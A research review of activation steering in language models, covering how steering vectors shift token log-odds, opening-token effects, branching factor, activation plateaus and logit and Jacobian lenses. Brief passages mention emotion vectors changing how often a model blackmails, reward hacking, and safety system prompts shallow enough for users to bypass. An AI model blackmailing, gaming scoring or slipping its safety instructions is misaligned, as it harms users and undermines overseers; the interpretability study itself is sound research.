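*Small Vectors, Big Effects* is more relevant to the question because its experiments involve steering. The researchers kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added at one layer to improve the model's maths. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one.

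No later layer processes this vector, so its effect on the logits is easy to read. It most favoured the token "To", as in "To solve this problem". In tests on 1,000 prompts, the vector increased token probabilities most for "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from steering.

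The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the vector mainly raised the probability of "Step" as the first token. With greedy decoding, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than using the vector, probably because the vector also disturbs later tokens, where it doesn't help.

In the Qwen model, a vector at the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. It worked mainly through the last layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It still made "To" more likely at the start, but later in the answer it also made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", or to start a new line or a code comment. The opening-token result may therefore be specific to the last layer. These vectors were also trained to improve accuracy, and a vector for a topic or an emotion might act at different places.

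*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples of steered answers that diverge from the original model's answers at a single token. The researchers weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours common words regardless of context, then compared the original and altered models' greedy answers to three maths problems. In one, the original model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and later left the birthday host out of the count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted the host correctly.

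The researchers present these examples as illustrations and do not claim to have isolated the token's effect. Under greedy decoding, any two different answers to the same prompt share their opening words and then split at one token, so the split alone does not show that the token caused the later difference. To show that "invited" made the difference, they would have to insert it into the original model's answer and check whether that model then counted the host.

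### How one token can affect a long text

A token at the start of a text can still affect it hundreds of tokens later. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working tended to be much longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First".

An opening token can affect the length of a model's working without changing the early text that follows. To test this, the researchers took existing working, replaced only the first token and kept the next 199 unchanged. For the smallest model, on grade-school maths, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" shortened the remaining working from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the shorter working still usually led to the correct answer. Changing "To" or "First" to "Okay" lengthened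 the remainder from 48 tokens to 510. The effect varied with the model and the task. On coding problems, switching to an opening associated with shorter working reduced the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

Liu and colleagues next compared the next-token distributions under "First" and "Okay" at every later position, with the rest of the text fixed. The 10% of positions with the highest Jensen–Shannon divergence accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These positions were more common near the beginning but also occurred much later.

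They then kept "First" at the start but, wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, drew the next token from the distribution the model would have had if the text had started with "Okay". The working became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The opposite replacement shortened it by 53% to 90%. Replacing the distribution at every third position, regardless of divergence, had a smaller effect even though it changed more positions. In a separate test, they prevented the sensitive positions from attending to the first token, which reduced the difference in the length of the working between the two openings by 51% to 96%.

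So the first token is decisive in that changing it alone has a large effect, but much of that effect depends on many later choices. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the most sensitive 10% is 100 positions. The researchers changed these positions only as a group, so it is unclear whether changing a few of them would have been enough. All three models were also trained on the output of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may share its tendencies.

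### Why few positions are open to influence

One reason for effects to concentrate is that models have little real choice at most tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the amount of choice with the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

$H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the whole text given the prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a branching factor of 3.

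The researchers compared base models with aligned versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to 0.18 nats of entropy per token. A text would have the same average entropy if about one token in four were an even choice between two tokens, which has 0.69 nats, and the rest were certain. Near-certainty was also common in Ko and colleagues' data on seven models, where 64% to 78% of all tokens had a probability above 99%.

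Steering can change little at such positions. If a token has a probability of 99.9%, lowering its log-odds by 1.63, the size of the shift in the wedding example, reduces its probability only to 99.5%. A steering vector applied at every token can therefore have most of its effect at just a few of them.

Models also tend to have fewer plausible next tokens to choose from as a text grows. Yang and colleagues found this even when they prompted models with random characters. When they replaced part of a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. This suggests that models narrow their options by conditioning on what they have already written. Early changes would then have more room to affect the outcome. This fits the average pattern in *Sparse but Critical*, where divergence was highest near the start of solutions, although individual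 solutions had peaks throughout.

Yang and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped when they restarted a model from the 25th or the 200th token of its own answers, which they interpret as commitment to a path. That result is hard to interpret because, if the sampling settings are unchanged, a new continuation has the same distribution as the original and should be just as accurate on average.

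In another experiment, a base model with 70 billion parameters wrote answers, and a smaller aligned model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor then fell towards the level of aligned models. The researchers suggest that alignment works partly by favouring a few stylistic openings, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable text. If so, the opening that a steering vector might otherwise influence is already fixed in aligned models. This could help explain why the last-layer vector was more effective in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, than in the instruction-trained Llama model, but the two differ in many other ways.

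### Adding substitutions one at a time

To test this view against the alternative that many small effects add up, researchers can insert a steered model's token choices into an unsteered model's text one at a time. After each substitution, the unsteered model finishes the text many times, and the researchers record how often the steered concept appears. If many small effects add up, each substitution should raise this frequency slightly. If a few tokens are decisive, the frequency should stay almost flat except for jumps at one or two substitutions.

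In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy began to improve after the first few substitutions and kept rising gradually, with "no sharp threshold". The reverse test produced a similarly smooth decline. These results support parts of both views, because the important changes occurred at a small share of positions, but their benefits accumulated across those positions.

However, these curves are averages over many solutions. Like averaged divergence curves, they could rise smoothly even if each solution's chance of success jumped only once. To distinguish a single jump from a gradual rise, the Qwen team would need to estimate the chance of success after each substitution within individual solutions, as Ko and colleagues did for ordinary text.

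To settle the question for steering, an experiment would need two copies of the same model, one with a concept vector added and one without. Both would process the same text, but each would keep its own key-value cache, so the unsteered copy would receive the steered copy's words but none of its internal states. The unsteered copy would write the text except at selected positions, where the steered copy would supply the tokens. In one set of completions, the selected positions would be the few where the copies' predictions differ most. In another, they would be drawn from the remaining positions, with enough of them to give the same total divergence.

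The concept should appear about equally often in both sets if small effects add up, and much more often in the first if a few tokens are decisive. Matching the number of substitutions instead would favour the decisive-token view, since tokens drawn where the copies nearly agree can't change much. The remaining positions might also contain too little divergence to make the match possible, in which case the steering effect would already be concentrated at the level of next-token probabilities.

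## The view that a small shift tips a choice the model was close to making

On this view, how much steering changes the text depends both on how far it moves the model's internal state and on how close the model already was to writing something else. A steering vector that favours "yes" over "no" should matter most on questions where the two answers were about equally likely, and may not visibly change the text when the model would almost always answer "no". The choice may be made at a single forking token, or it may affect a whole completion, such as which persona the model adopts.

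### A formula for the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. It covers steering and a second way of changing a model's behaviour, which is to put worked examples in the prompt:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a concept $c$, such as a persona, against its absence $c'$, given the prompt $x$. On the right, $m$ is the steering magnitude and $a$ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the log-odds. The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $\gamma$ sets how much they count, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose weight. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the steering strength $\alpha$ used elsewhere.)

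The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which adds the logarithm of the new evidence's likelihood ratio to the existing log-odds. If every example fits $c$ and contradicts $c'$, and all count equally, the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. Earlier studies found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so the researchers multiply $N$ by $N^{-\alpha}$. For the steering term, they assume the log-odds depend linearly on the state's projection on a concept direction $d$. Adding $m\,d$ to the state raises its inner product with $d$ by $m\lVert d \rVert^2$ whatever the prompt, so the log-odds shift by a constant $a\,m$.

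The concept becomes more likely than its absence when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the right side to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This applies only while $a\,m + b$ is negative, because otherwise the model reaches the crossover without any examples. Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering ($m = 0$), the model needs 36 examples to reach the crossover. It needs 16 at $m = 1$, four at $m = 2$ and none at $m = 3$. With 16 examples in the prompt, raising $m$ from 0 to 2 takes the concept's probability from 12% to 88%.

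To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so steering couldn't succeed just by favouring one word. The researchers fitted the formula's four constants to average answer probabilities at some steering magnitudes, then used them to predict the averages at others.

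Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. The figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted probabilities well for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98) and for a sentiment task with swapped labels (0.96). It did less well for personas that the model adopts readily (0.87).

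These correlations are a weaker test of the formula than they appear. Most of the held-out magnitudes lie between magnitudes used for fitting, so the formula mainly had to interpolate along a smooth curve. Averaging over prompts also smooths the curve. Even if each prompt flipped abruptly from one answer to the other at its own steering strength, the average could still be S-shaped. The fit therefore doesn't establish that steering shifts every prompt by the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data. A single constant $a$ also can't represent the disagreement among training examples that Braun links to unreliable steering.

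The formula also holds only for moderate steering. It worked for magnitudes between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers approached an even split between "Yes" and "No", regardless of how many examples were in the prompt. Every persona test measured the probability of a one-word answer, so the experiments don't show whether the formula describes longer texts.

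### The same shift on different prompts

Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, as it did with the smaller shift in the wedding example.

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after adding 3 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 12% | 11 |
| −3 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
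| −1.5 | 18% | 82% | 64 |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 4 |

A researcher who sampled 100 steered completions of the first prompt would have about an even chance of never seeing the behaviour. On the third prompt, the same internal change would produce it in half the completions.

When the program samples at random, a small shift has a limited effect even on a close choice. Near 50%, a shift of 0.1 in log-odds changes a token's probability by only 2.5 percentage points. The effect can be much larger with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If the model gives one token 51% and another 49%, a shift of 0.1 toward the second raises its probability to 51.5%, and the program now always chooses it instead of never choosing it. Many programs sample at a "temperature" below 1, which falls between these cases. They divide the logits by the temperature first, so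 a temperature of 0.5 doubles every shift in log-odds.

If this explanation is right, a token-level readout taken at the choice itself and expressed in log-odds should show the full shift. The gap would then come from comparing probabilities measured on neutral text with completions of a prompt where the choice was close.

Researchers often study behaviours that are already close to balanced. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steering raised the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 86%, a shift of 2.2 in log-odds. The same shift would have raised a rate of 1% to only 8.5%. But that study used strong steering, so it isn't an example of a small internal change.

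The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues allows a similar calculation. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and summarised its preferences as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At a strength of 0.5, steering with the "blissful" vector raised ratings by 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

On the standard Elo scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so these changes shift the log-odds by 1.22 and −1.74. Against an equally rated alternative, the model would choose an activity 77% of the time after the "blissful" shift and 15% after the "hostile" one. If the model had preferred the alternative 99% of the time, the "blissful" shift would only raise how often it chooses the activity from 1% to 3%. In the Elo formula, a change in rating has the same effect on the odds against every alternative,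 so average ratings can't test whether this is true of the model's choices.

Emotion vectors may also change how often the model blackmails by tipping choices it was close to making. If so, steering should change the rate much more in scenarios where the unsteered model sometimes blackmails than in those where it almost never does, while shifting the log-odds by about the same amount in both. A large change in the rate in a single scenario isn't enough to show this, because a strong push could cause it even if the choice wasn't close. The same comparison would work for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

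### What happens as steering gets stronger

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* offers a theory of how a model's output changes with steering strength. It uses a simplified model in which a matrix turns each context's state directly into logits, and each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering with a difference-of-means vector at strength $\alpha$ then adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of each token $z$, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. Here

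$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P}\log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N}\log p(z \mid c_i)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are sets of $q$ contexts with and without the concept. $M(z)$ is high for tokens that are much more likely when the concept is present. The softmax formula gives the steered probabilities:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average of $M$ across tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. Stronger steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, which raises this average. Most tokens eventually fall below it, so their probability rises, peaks and then declines. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

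For example, suppose a model chooses between "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with $M$ equal to 0, 2 and 3.

| Steering strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 66% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 30% | 56% | 87% |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 99% |

The combined probability of the two words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts for the whole target concept. Measuring "happy" alone would make the effect appear to start reversing by strength 3.

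The theory also helps explain why average prediction scores hardly react to weak steering. Near zero, the increase in the model's average loss on ordinary text is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

with the variance averaged over contexts. Halving the strength therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter, but it cuts the shift in the concept's log-odds only by about half. In the example, a strength of 0.2 raises the log-odds of the joy words by 0.44 and the average loss by 0.0055 nats. At a strength of 0.1 the figures are 0.22 and 0.0013. Weak steering can thus affect a close choice while leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

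The researchers tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and depression. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. To measure concepts in written text, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used a judge model to check each completion for the concept. The curves showing how often the concept appeared were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. At very high strengths, the vector is so much larger than the rest of the state that little else remains after the model rescales the total, so the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt.

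The paper also describes the opposite case, where steering may raise the probabilities of a concept's tokens but leave them too low to be sampled often. The share of completions containing the concept then looks constant, even though a token-level readout shows the change.

Other experiments also found thresholds. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for instance, adds a constant directly to the logits of tokens typical of a desired style, without changing internal states. It reports that accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, as assessed by a judge, was 65% with a constant of 1 and 85% with 1.5, then fell at 2 and 2.5. Raising the constant from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the odds of a favoured token by only 1.65. The jump in accuracy could be explained by the model already being close to choosing favoured tokens, or by small effects adding up over many tokens.

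Two-way odds can't describe every response to steering. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) examines five traits and finds three patterns:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output abruptly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new and stable kind of output.
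- For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour of asking the user, without putting any other action in its place.

Only the tool-use result resembles a switch from one stable behaviour to another, and even there the model did worse during the transition. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a shift as well as its size, partly because the model stayed coherent with the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 3 but not with the deference vector. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the same multiplier produced a larger shift, and size alone might explain the difference.

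Steering can also produce text outside the options a researcher is comparing. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a strength at which behaviour flips, a range that works best and a point where the output collapses. In Qwen2.5 models, strengths of 0.03 or more also triggered Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when steering towards hostility. A comparison of two English answers would miss these words.

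### Plateaus and boundaries

Experiments on early layers contradict the log-odds formula's prediction that even the smallest push has a proportionate effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the state after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another in 50 small steps. They changed only the last token position and recorded how far the final state moved.

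When the two prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped partway through and then levelled off. It changed at a nearly constant rate for similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The researchers infer that the space of states contains stable regions with sharp boundaries. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and it was absent in randomly initialised models.

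Janiak and colleagues also measured the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, and it followed a similar path. So for these prompts, equal steps in the internal state did not produce equal steps in log-odds. A flat stretch in probability alone would not contradict the formula, because a straight line in log-odds can produce an S-shaped curve in probability.

Stable regions weaken the tipping view when the state is far from a boundary, because the model damps a small push there and the log-odds may change by less than usual. They strengthen it near a boundary, where a small push can have a much larger effect than the formula predicts. Whether a choice is close would then depend on the state's distance from a boundary, which may not be clear from the next-token probabilities.

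The choice of layer may explain part of the conflict. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump when they altered the state after the seventh layer instead of the first. Bigelow and colleagues steered each model at the layer where steering worked best, which would tend to select layers with little damping.

Damping also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states at an early layer of six models while keeping their length fixed, then measured the change near the last layer. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. The researchers recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold, both for single concept directions and for mixtures of two. They modelled the response to a push $v$ as

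$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i^\top v|^{\,p}\Big)$$

where the $f_i$ are directions of length one, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $F$ is a function of the total. If $p = 2$, a mixture passes the threshold as easily as its components do, once their sensitivities are taken into account. If $p$ is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push.

For concept directions built from contrasting prompts, $p$ averaged 2.42 in the main tests, compared with 2.03 for random directions. The difference held across models and settings, but its practical effect is small. If two directions are equally sensitive and $p = 2.42$, an even mixture of them needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone.

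Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret these plateaus as a sign of error correction. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must suppress interference between the concepts while still responding to each one. They acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness to noise, or a tendency of later layers to return unusual states to the normal range.

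The steered text required much larger shifts than the small ones that models damp. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B continued "The other day I met someone who" with a man thinking of moving to Austin. After a 30-degree rotation towards poverty, it wrote about a man too poor to buy food. A rotation of that size moves a state by about half its length.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) follows an injected vector through the later layers. The change in the state along the vector's direction decayed exponentially, and the altered state became more similar to the unaltered one. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens perturbations. Later layers could also contribute to these measurements by converting the change into other directions, and by adding so much to both states that the difference becomes relatively smaller. The paper also uses this weakening to explain why injections at late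 layers fail to affect the output. But those injections pass through fewer layers, so weakening alone should reduce them less.

### When the size of the internal change matters

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports evidence that the size of an internal change matters to its effect, at least for answer tokens. Size would be a poor guide to the effect if it mattered far more how close the model already was to making the choice. The researchers gave 11 models pairs of multiple-choice prompts with the same meaning but different wording, then removed the difference between the two internal states at one of three depths.

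For Qwen1.5-4B on one set of questions, rewording changed the log-probability of a token by 2.49 on average, or about a factor of 12 in probability. Removing the difference a quarter of the way through the network reduced this change to 1.66, removing it halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and removing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. The other models and question sets showed the same trend. But removing a difference removes its direction as well as its size, so the experiment can't show that size alone was responsible.

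In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compare changes in models' internal states with changes in their whole responses. They ran 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 questions under 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. For each prompt, they calculated the share of layers in which the pattern of internal states clearly differed from the pattern without a system prompt. They also used ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between texts, to measure how much the wording of each model's responses varied across the prompts.

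Models with changes in more layers also produced more varied text, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Without prompts that required a specific format, the correlation was 0.65, but the reported p-value (0.032) fits a sample of 11 models, not 17.

The text of the two models at the extremes differs less than the correlation suggests. System prompts clearly changed 69% of the layers in OLMo-2-7B and 4% in SmolLM2-1.7B, a 16-fold difference, but the scores for variation in the text were 0.68 and 0.49, only a 1.4-fold difference. SmolLM2's responses thus varied considerably even though few of its layers crossed the threshold. Greedy decoding may have contributed, because one changed token can alter the rest of a response.

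Each model is a single point in this correlation, so the correlation doesn't show whether a larger shift on a given prompt changes the text more. Differences in architecture and training could also affect both quantities. Usama and Chang also tested for causal effects within each model by replacing states with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five most changed layers affected the output more than replacing the five least changed ones. This supports the idea that the size of the shift matters, but the result was almost guaranteed because the replacement states in the least changed layers were very similar to the originals.

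Safety instructions clearly changed only 7% of layers on average across the 14 smaller models, compared with 50% for personas such as a Shakespearean actor. Usama and Chang conclude that these instructions have a shallow effect, which would help explain why users can bypass them. But their questions covered general tasks such as factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. An instruction to refuse harmful requests could add 3 to the log-odds of a refusal and still leave the answer to a geography question unchanged, because a refusal was so unlikely already. Running the same system prompts on borderline requests would show whether such a small internal change can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

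## The view that token-level readouts miss what the state contains

A language model is likely to predict "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". A next-token readout at "Japan" therefore barely separates the two prompts, although the internal states there may already differ in ways that matter for what comes next. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, found such a difference in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting one prompt's state from the other's and applying the final prediction step gave words such as "location" and "city" for the capital prompt, and "currencies" and "denomination" for the currency prompt. At "is", the same subtraction gave "Tokyo" and "London" for the capital prompt, and "yen" and "dollar" for the currency prompt.

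On this view, a state can carry information that later computation uses but that doesn't yet favor any next token. When that information changes, the generated text changes, but a readout in terms of vocabulary hardly does.

A readout at one position, or a lens at one layer, can miss information in the model's state. But by the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of its conditional next-token probabilities, so that information can affect the text only by changing some next-token distribution. Most of the evidence concerns lenses at intermediate layers.

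### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors for 12 short tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average state at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average for 15 prompts without them. Nadaf added each vector to the last token's state in new prompts and kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths.

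Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the same models without steering, and recorded how often the correct answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the best layer. With a pass mark of 10% for each method, steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone succeeded in ten, the lens alone in three, and neither in one. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens never scored above 5.6%. The paper's comparison of prompt templates lists 67% for steering on the same task. For naming a word's first letter, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 96% with steering and 4.7% with the lens.

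The vectors themselves also looked meaningless through the lens. On average, at most 3.5% of the 50 tokens the lens ranked highest for each vector were correct answers to any question in the task, even though some of these vectors steered the model with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. We should expect this, because averaging over examples such as "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" removes the individual answers and leaves what the examples share. Later layers then have to combine the instruction with the country in the prompt. Consistent with this, the best layer for adding a vector was typically 12 layers before the first layer at which the lens decoded the answer.

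Nadaf considered whether the lens failed only because intermediate layers use different coordinates from the last layer. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer. Nadaf's version, which rescaled and shifted each coordinate, closed only one of 14 gaps. (The paper counts 14 cases in this analysis and ten in the others.) But this version couldn't mix coordinates, so it would still have missed an answer stored along a rotated direction.

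A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. There is only weak evidence for treating the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, as Nadaf does. Three of them involve naming an object's colour, which has only about eight possible answers. A probe can put nearly all of those in its top ten without using the state, and control probes trained on shuffled answers scored higher than the real ones. The probe also failed where the information was plainly present. On past tenses in base Llama, it found the answer for 6% of unseen words, compared with 68% for the logit lens.

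Nadaf tested whether specific states caused the answers by patching states between runs steered with vectors from matching and mismatched prompt templates. In base Llama, patching a single layer recovered up to 87% of correct capitals and 93% of first letters. The most effective layers were mostly between 12 and 18 of 32. So states that the logit lens cannot decode can still determine an answer. But patching recovered no more than 20% of Spanish translations, even though steering could produce them with at least 90% accuracy in every model.

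Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between steering and the lens. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens counted as successful only if it gave the answer's first token as the very next token. At the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's own next-token prediction. Yet even with steering, the lens score for capitals in base Llama peaked at 7.8%. If that figure covers the last layer, most of the correct capitals must have come after the first generated token, or begun with a token that the lens test didn't count. In the first case, the lens would have missed them because it was applied one or two words too early.

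### Where the logit lens predicts steering

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. For 24 concepts defined by pairs of single-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. Billa then measured how much steering raised the target answer's next-token probability, using as the steering vector the difference between the average states for prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. Across concepts, the highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in probability, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

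Some of this comes from concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

Lens accuracy also helped to identify the right layer for steering. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, where lens accuracy was zero, left the completion unchanged. The accuracy of trained probes was much less useful for choosing a layer. A linear probe could identify the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but for sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer overall.

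Billa's explanation is that the final prediction step is roughly additive:

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Here $h$ is the state, $d$ is the steering vector and $C$ is the lens. If applying the lens to the vector itself gives the target a high score, adding the vector should make the target more likely. This account fits one exception, odd and even numbers in Gemma, where lens accuracy reached 27% but steering had almost no effect. When the lens was applied to that vector, the target ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary.

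The two studies differ mostly because they use different kinds of vector. Billa averaged prompts that share an answer, so the average retains the answer and the vector can point at a word. Nadaf averaged prompts with different answers, so the average retains only the task. Billa also measured success by the probability of the same word that the lens is used to detect, which favours a close match. For refusal, which has no single target word, Billa replaced lens accuracy with a measure of how well a direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

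But they conflict on one practical point. Billa advises that steering will have a negligible effect if lens accuracy stays below 5% at every layer. In base Llama, the correct first letter was never among the lens's top ten tokens, yet Nadaf's function vector produced it 46% of the time. A good lens reading is therefore evidence that a vector can push a model towards a word, but a poor one is weak evidence about whether a vector can change the task.

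Vectors for topics and emotions may be more like Billa's. For example, the logit lens detects the emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any gap between their effects on single tokens and their effects on completions probably has a different explanation.

### The J-lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at an intermediate layer as it does at the end of the network. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates what later layers usually do with the direction. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which argues that models keep a small set of concepts available for both reasoning and verbal report. The method works as follows:

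1. Take the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its coordinates would change each coordinate of the final-layer state at a position $t'$, which can be the same position or any later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobian over starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

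3. To read a state, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the usual final prediction step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

4. Sort the vocabulary by the resulting scores and read the words at the top.

If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. A toy example with two coordinates shows the difference. Suppose the final step scores "the" by the first coordinate and "Texas" by the second, and the state is $(1, 0)$. The logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "Texas" a score of 0. Now suppose that later layers, on average, keep both coordinates and add twice the first to the second:

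$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens gives "Texas" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1. For editing, the J-lens direction for "Texas" is $J^\top(0,1) = (2, 1)$, while the logit lens direction is $(0, 1)$.

The J-lens averages over prompts, which separates a general tendency to produce a word from the use of a concept in one particular context. It also averages over later positions, which brings in effects on text beyond the next token. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it output only the count, but the J-lens also listed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which was the next token. The readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switched to the predicted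 next token.

A list of words doesn't show that the model uses them. To test that, researchers can swap one concept for another inside a state and run the remaining layers. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, did this in Gemma-3-4B. They first measured how much of the old word a state held, $c = h \cdot u$, where $u$ is the old word's direction scaled to length one. They then edited the state:

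$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + s\,|c|\,w - c\,u$$

Here $w$ is the new word's direction, also of length one. The edit removes the old word's component and adds $s$ times as much along $w$, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

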